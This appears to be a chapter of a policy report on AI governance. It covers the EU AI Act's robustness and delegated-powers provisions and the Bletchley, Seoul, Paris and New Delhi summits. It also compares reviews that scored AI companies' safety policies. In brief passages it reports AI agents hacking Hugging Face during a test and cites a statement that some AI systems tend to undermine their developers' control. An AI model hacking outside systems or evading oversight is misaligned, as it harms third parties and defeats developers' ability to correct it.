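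The submission proposed adding red-teaming, rewards for finding safety faults, hardware security and threat modelling to Article 15, which covers robustness and cybersecurity. None of these made it into the article, though Annex XI lists red-teaming as an example of the testing that developers of models with systemic risk must describe. The group also wanted a reference to mechanisms that stop a system when its inputs or outputs leave a predefined "safe" range. Recital 75 of the final Act mentions fail-safe plans that interrupt a system outside "predetermined boundaries", though recitals only help to interpret the law. The resemblance is close, but the idea is standard in safety engineering and may not have come from the submission.

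The Act's rules on incident reporting are closer to what Clarke and colleagues wanted than the table suggests. Providers must report serious incidents to national authorities, which notify the Commission, and since the Omnibus some reports go directly to the AI Office, the Commission's enforcement body for AI. The Commission will therefore hold most of the material for an anonymised database. Clarke and colleagues wanted other companies to be able to learn from such a database, but the Act doesn't require the Commission to share one.

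### How much should the Commission be able to add?

The main reason to give the Commission broad powers is that nobody can list AI's future uses in advance. Clarke and colleagues pointed out that even regulators who can update their lists often do so slowly, as in arms control. ChatGPT supports their case because it soon became the sort of general assistant they had described.

Businesses reasonably objected that the draft lacked clear definitions and defined AI too broadly, a complaint the European AI Forum made on behalf of several national AI associations in its *Feedback to the European Commission’s regulation proposal on the Artificial Intelligence Act* (2021). Legal certainty for investors was also one of the Commission's objectives, according to a European Parliament summary. Under the current Act, a start-up that sells legal advice to tenants can read Annex III and see that it isn't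 covered. Under the Cambridge version, the Commission could cover it with a delegated act, which takes effect unless Parliament or the Council objects within three months, or six if either extends the period. A long transition period would have made this easier to accept, but the submission did not propose one.

The EU treaties are a bigger obstacle. Under Article 290 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, a law can give the Commission power to amend only its "non-essential elements", and must define the objectives, content, scope and duration of that power. In a 2012 case about border surveillance, the EU's Court of Justice held that rules requiring political choices between conflicting interests are essential, so the legislature must make them.

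Adding another recruitment tool to the employment area is easy to defend as an update, but deciding that the EU should regulate AI that recommends news is much closer to a political choice, because it requires weighing free expression against the protection of public debate. Deleting the first condition might still have survived a legal challenge, since new uses would have had to be as dangerous as existing ones. The societal harm test was more vulnerable because the submission gave examples of such harm but did not define it or say what level of risk would be "substantial". The test would have been much stronger with a definition and a comparison with systems already listed.

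The Act lets the Commission add uses, while Parliament and the Council decide on areas. This division is sensible but could be slow, since the Act itself took more than three years to pass. The Omnibus was much faster. The Commission proposed it in November 2025, and it became law the following July, with new bans on AI systems that make child sexual abuse material or sexual images of people without their consent. But the negotiators had a deadline, because the high-risk rules were due to apply that August.

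### The Act since August 2026

Those rules now apply from 2 December 2027 for Annex III uses and from 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The EU delayed them mainly because the technical standards weren't ready. Europe's standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025 and had published only one standard by October 2026, according to the European Parliament's timeline. Raposo, who considers the high-risk rules excessive, argued in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (2026) that the EU had delayed the rules without fixing them.

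The delay also affects Article 7, so the Commission cannot use its power to add high-risk uses until December 2027, more than six years after Clarke and colleagues called that power too narrow. Systems already on the market by the relevant date are mostly exempt until their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030.

The rules for general-purpose models are further ahead, having applied since August 2025. The Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026. It can demand information, evaluate a model, order a company to withdraw it, and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Some of the first rules the Commission can enforce therefore address the problem that Clarke and colleagues wanted it to deal with early.

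The AI Office also supervises most systems whose developer built the underlying model, as well as AI built into very large online platforms. One reason given in the Omnibus for the second power is the platforms' potential to cause "complex and large societal harms". The two powers would put many digital assistants under a single European regulator, but they don't make those assistants high-risk. The code of practice for general-purpose models, a voluntary guide to the Act's duties, is more likely to apply to a biased assistant. Companies that sign its safety chapter agree to assess four specified risks, including harmful manipulation.

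It is unclear whether anyone from AI:FAR helped write the code or advised the negotiators after 2021. The programme's clearest link to the Act today is Ó hÉigeartaigh's nomination to chair the scientific panel. The panel can formally alert the AI Office if it suspects a model poses a concrete risk across the EU, and the Commission can then investigate.

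## The Bletchley summit and the summits that followed

The UK hosted the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023, when neither the UK nor the EU had a law covering the most capable models. About 150 people attended, according to the UK government's *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023). In the Bletchley Declaration, 28 countries and the EU recognised that frontier AI could do serious harm and agreed to study the risks together. They also backed a "State of the Science" report led by Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award-winning AI researcher. On the second day, some of the governments and the leading developers agreed that states should help test new models before release. In the UK, the new AI Safety Institute took on this work.

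The UK government's official guest list, *AI Safety Summit* (2023), includes 46 academic and civil society bodies. Oxford, the Centre for the Governance of AI and Whittlestone's employer, CLTR, are among them, but AI:FAR, LCFI, CSER and the University of Cambridge are not. The list covers only organisations, so someone from Cambridge might have attended for another body. Cambridge's clearest contribution came from outside the summit, in the few days before it opened.

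### Scoring the companies' policies

Leading AI companies published their safety policies on 27 October at the Technology Secretary's request, according to the UK government's *Leading frontier AI companies publish safety policies*. On the same day the government published *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* (2023), a guide to 42 practices in nine categories: responsible capability scaling, model evaluations, information sharing, security, vulnerability reporting, labels for AI-generated material, research on risks, prevention of misuse, and control of training data.

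Ó hÉigeartaigh, Lannquist and colleagues, in *Rapid review finds leading AI companies are not meeting UK Government best practice*, compared six companies' policies with the guide. (They did not score a seventh company, Inflection.) The nine authors were part of a group of 15 researchers who did the scoring, with backgrounds in AI safety, governance, security and forecasting. A company got 2 points for each practice its policy met, 1 if it might meet it and 0 if it failed to. At least two people assigned or checked every score. The maximum was 2 × 42 = 84 points, so

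score = points ÷ 84 × 100%

A score of 90% or more earned an A. Each ten-point band below that earned one grade lower, down to an E for 50–60% and an F for anything under 50%.

| Company | Score | Grade | Did well on | Lost points on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 82% | B | Capability scaling, as the only company with a published policy | Training data, because it answered only about user data |
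| Google DeepMind | 75% | C | Making teams ask a dedicated data team before using data | Capability scaling, with a policy still in preparation |
| Microsoft | 75% | C | Security | Capability scaling, where it pointed to OpenAI's unfinished policy |
| OpenAI | 74% | C | Safety research | Capability scaling, with a policy not yet published |
| Amazon | 58% | E | Physical security of data centres | Information sharing, with no commitment to outside audits |
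| Meta | 48% | F | Research on risks | Security of model weights and monitoring of misuse |

All six companies met one of the 42 practices, "Conduct research to advance AI safety", and got 2 points each for it. Ó hÉigeartaigh and colleagues suspected that it was too vague and suggested that the government tighten it. No company met the practice of inviting outsiders to assess its training data and sharing the results of its own data audits. None was ready for worst-case misuse either; readiness would include being able to withdraw a model quickly. All six were fairly weak on sharing information with governments.

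Responsible capability scaling means deciding in advance which levels of risk would require stronger safeguards, and preparing to pause if those safeguards aren't in place. The guide lists seven practices under this heading, worth up to 14 points. Anthropic finished about six points ahead of DeepMind and Microsoft, so its scaling policy alone could explain its lead.

The review's main finding was that no company met more than 82% of the practices, but this percentage counts a possibly met practice as half of a clearly met one. A company could therefore get 50% without clearly meeting any. Anthropic's 82% is about 69 of 84 points, which could mean that it clearly met 27 practices (64% of them) and possibly met the other 15. OpenAI was about one point behind DeepMind and Microsoft, which is too small a difference to rank them.

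The scores also measure what companies wrote, which may differ from what they did. A company with good safeguards and a short policy would score badly, and Amazon's policy was short. The work was also done quickly, since other people were citing the results by 31 October, four days after the policies came out. All nine authors were among the scorers, and they concluded that the results showed a need for regulation, so a sceptic might suspect them of marking harshly. They published the whole spreadsheet and invited readers to change the scores, which is a good answer to that suspicion, although few people would recheck 252 entries.

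The government's guide was a weaker standard than "best practice" suggests. Officials called it a "potential menu", did not recommend any particular combination, and warned that some of the practices might prove infeasible or undesirable. They did want people to use it to compare company policies, so the review used it fairly. But a company that omitted a practice had not necessarily done anything wrong. The scoring also gave every practice equal weight, including preparing to pause development.

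Meta's F depended heavily on the dispute over open models, which anyone can download. Meta lost most of its points on securing model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and on monitoring misuse, and both are much harder for a company that releases its models this way. Some participants at Bletchley thought open models posed particular risks, while others valued the innovation and transparency they allow.

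### Other people's scores

Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit concerned with the dangers of advanced AI, ranked the same six policies with help from Matthew Gray. In MIRI's *Thoughts on the AI Safety Summit company policy requests and responses* (2023), Soares put Anthropic first and OpenAI a close second, followed by DeepMind, Microsoft, Amazon and Meta. Gray rated OpenAI level with Anthropic. Both agreed with the Cambridge group about the bottom two, but differed from it mainly in rating OpenAI well above DeepMind and Microsoft.

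The Cambridge group had checked whether the companies' policies matched the government's list, while Soares and Gray judged whether the policies were any good. Soares would have given every company an F. Gray gave OpenAI credit for admitting that current methods of controlling AI won't work on systems much smarter than people. There is no obvious way to reward that admission in a checklist of practices. He also noticed that Microsoft never mentioned biological weapons or catastrophes, yet it tied with DeepMind in the Cambridge review. That is a serious weakness in the checklist, since catastrophic misuse was one of the main reasons for holding the summit. The checklist's advantage is that anyone who disagrees with a total can find the exact entry they would change.

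Soares thought written policies mattered much less than behaviour, and wanted independent actuaries to estimate how much risk each company was creating. Nobody has set up such a panel on the scale he had in mind, but later reviewers used more evidence or stricter standards.

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scored 16 companies on promises they had made to the US government. It used 30 yes-or-no indicators and counted only what the companies had disclosed by the end of 2024. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and the average was 53%. The average for the security of model weights was 17%, though some companies may have good security that they prefer not to describe.

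In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored 12 companies' policies against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Like the Cambridge group, they assessed only the documents. Anthropic came first again, but with only 34%, and the median was 18%. Anthropic's drop from 82% is not evidence that its policy got worse, because risk management in the nuclear industry is a far tougher standard than the government's menu.

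The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) goes further beyond company policies. Seven experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators, including safety benchmarks, serious incidents and military use. Anthropic got a C+, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each got a C, and Meta got a D+. Amazon and Microsoft were not among the nine companies.

The Cambridge review's most urgent request was for companies to publish capability scaling policies. At the next summit, in Seoul, sixteen companies promised to publish such policies, and four more did so later. According to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), twelve companies had published policies by December 2025, including all six that the Cambridge group scored. But the Future of Life Institute found in July 2026 that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped pledges to pause unilaterally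 if the danger became too great, and that some had made a pause depend on what competitors did. A one-off review can't detect such changes, and the Cambridge group doesn't appear to have repeated its review.

### Ó hÉigeartaigh's response to the Declaration

On the first day of the summit, Ó hÉigeartaigh (2023), in *Comment on the Bletchley Declaration*, called the agreement an important step forward. He thought the companies' policies still lacked key details, and wanted academics, civil society and governments to oversee them. He also thought methods for testing AI were immature, and wrote that it was "exceptionally challenging" to guarantee the safety of a system that can take many kinds of action in an open-ended environment. He asked governments and companies to give outside researchers the resources to improve the tests.

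A week later, in an opinion piece for the University of Cambridge titled *The AI Summit was a promising start*, Ó hÉigeartaigh (2023) wrote that voluntary self-regulation was not enough for technology this powerful. He wanted regulators to be able to intervene at every stage of an AI system's development, as they do with new medicines. A regulator that only approves finished models can't prevent harm during training or testing. The OpenAI agents that hacked Hugging Face in July 2026 did so during a test, which makes his argument stronger now than in 2023.

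Similarly, some participants at Bletchley suggested that governments test models early in training runs, and several said that voluntary commitments would eventually need a legal basis. The UK government listed both ideas among the more ambitious policies to discuss at later summits.

Ó hÉigeartaigh hoped that the next two summits, in South Korea and France, would settle which standards had to be international and which each country could decide for itself. He considered Chinese participation crucial and described China's rules on generative AI as some of the most robust in the world. He also objected that most countries had been absent. Kenya, Nigeria, Rwanda, India, Indonesia and Brazil were on the guest list, but he wanted much wider representation of the Global South, so that AI would not belong to "a club of wealthy countries". The UK and its partners announced an £80 million programme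 for responsible AI in Africa, which might help African countries use AI but would not give them a say in the rules.

Lastly, he argued that extreme risks must not distract from existing problems such as bias, hate speech and election misinformation. Greg Clark, who chaired the Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, was blunter. In *Bletchley Park AI summit SITC Chair comment* (2023), he praised the summit but noted that existential risk was only one of his committee's twelve challenges. He wanted the government to treat "here-and-now issues as a priority", including bias, faked speech and the exposure of personal data.

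The two men agreed on a lot, but Clark wanted action on present harms first, while Ó hÉigeartaigh devoted most of his article to frontier models. Many people at the summit also said that current harms deserved equal urgency, but its main practical results, the testing plan and the scientific report, were about frontier AI, so Clark's concern was reasonable.

### Seoul, Paris and New Delhi

The second summit, on 21 and 22 May 2024, was smaller and took place partly online, according to CSIS's *The AI Seoul Summit*. AI:FAR had no visible role in it. Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit* (2024) reported that ten governments and the EU agreed to start an international network of AI safety institutes. Institutes that share their methods could make it easier to agree on the international standards Ó hÉigeartaigh wanted, though not necessarily to enforce them.

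The Paris summit of February 2025, where AI:FAR also had no visible role, was a setback for those hopes. CSIS's *France’s AI Action Summit* describes a shift in focus from AI safety to AI adoption, and RUSI's *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?* criticises the event for "boosterism". But France opened the summit to far more countries, about 100 according to RUSI's *We Need to Avert an AI Safety Winter*.

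India's summit, held in New Delhi in February 2026, was the first in a Global South country and drew delegates from over 100 countries, according to IAPS's *Takeaways from the India AI Impact Summit* (2026). Its official aim was "demonstrable impact", with a focus on inclusive growth. Cambridge Judge Business School ran a session there, described in its *Frugal AI takes the stage at India AI Impact Summit 2026* (2026), and researchers from CHIA (2026), another Cambridge centre, also attended. Nobody from AI:FAR is known to have taken part.

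The later summits had the wider representation Ó hÉigeartaigh had asked for, but they paid less attention to safety. Wider representation may not have caused the change, since France, a rich country with its own AI developers, turned towards adoption a year before India did. Still, a country that doesn't build frontier models has good reason to care more about getting access to AI than about how other countries test it. International safety standards would have to offer such countries something, and neither of Ó hÉigeartaigh's 2023 pieces explains what.

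### Work with Chinese researchers

The public record of his work on Chinese participation is clearer. In April 2025 the Singapore Conference on AI listed him as co-chair of the International AI Governance Programme at the World AI Conference, and as the leader of several projects on AI governance with researchers in China and elsewhere. The World AI Conference takes place in Shanghai and is China's flagship AI event, according to Concordia AI's *Special Edition* (2025). China's premier, Li Qiang, gave its opening speech in July 2025.

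Just before that conference, Ó hÉigeartaigh signed a statement in Shanghai as director of AI:FAR. It came from the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), a series of meetings between Chinese and other scientists and governance experts. Turing Award winners Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Andrew Yao also signed. IDAIS's *Bringing together senior scientists from around the world to mitigate extreme risks* does not list him as a signatory of the three earlier statements, from 2023 and 2024.

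The signatories warned that some AI systems already show both the ability and the tendency to undermine their developers' control. They made three requests:

1. governments should require developers to test advanced models for safety and monitor them before and after release;
2. countries should agree on "red lines", meaning things an AI system must never do, with an international body to coordinate standards and check compliance;
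3. researchers should develop systems that are safe by design, so that developers don't have to add the safeguards later.

The second request is a more specific version of Ó hÉigeartaigh's post-Bletchley call for international standards. He also signed the Global Call for AI Red Lines as an individual. The scientists presented the Shanghai statement to senior Chinese officials and technology executives. Few Western researchers get that opportunity, but it is unclear whether any official acted on the statement.

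In 2025 he also became co-chair of the International Research Network on AI Development and Governance (AIR Net) with Yi Zeng of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, who was later one of the seven experts behind the *AI Safety Index*. The network belongs to an alliance of scientific organisations in the region covered by China's Belt and Road programme. Its members include researchers from Brazil, Russia and Germany, but AIR Net's *The Role and Mission of Researchers in AI Development and Governance* (2025) lists 30 expert members, 22 of whom work at institutions in mainland China or Hong Kong.

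The network's founding statement is much vaguer than the one from Shanghai. It asks researchers to take a neutral and long-term view, warn of risks early and turn their findings into policy recommendations. It contains no red lines and makes no specific request of any government or company. That probably made it easy to sign, and a general statement may be enough for a network set up for joint research.

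One risk of this work is that foreign co-chairs lend credibility to events that the Chinese government uses for its own diplomacy. DigiChina's *Forum* describes the July 2026 World AI Conference, where Xi Jinping gave the keynote speech, as a crucial venue for China to promote its model of global AI development. By then the US and China were taking tit-for-tat cybersecurity measures aimed at frontier models. Contact between researchers is more valuable when governments are at odds, but each side is also more likely to distrust the people who maintain it. It is unclear whether Ó hÉigeartaigh still co-chaired the governance programme that year.
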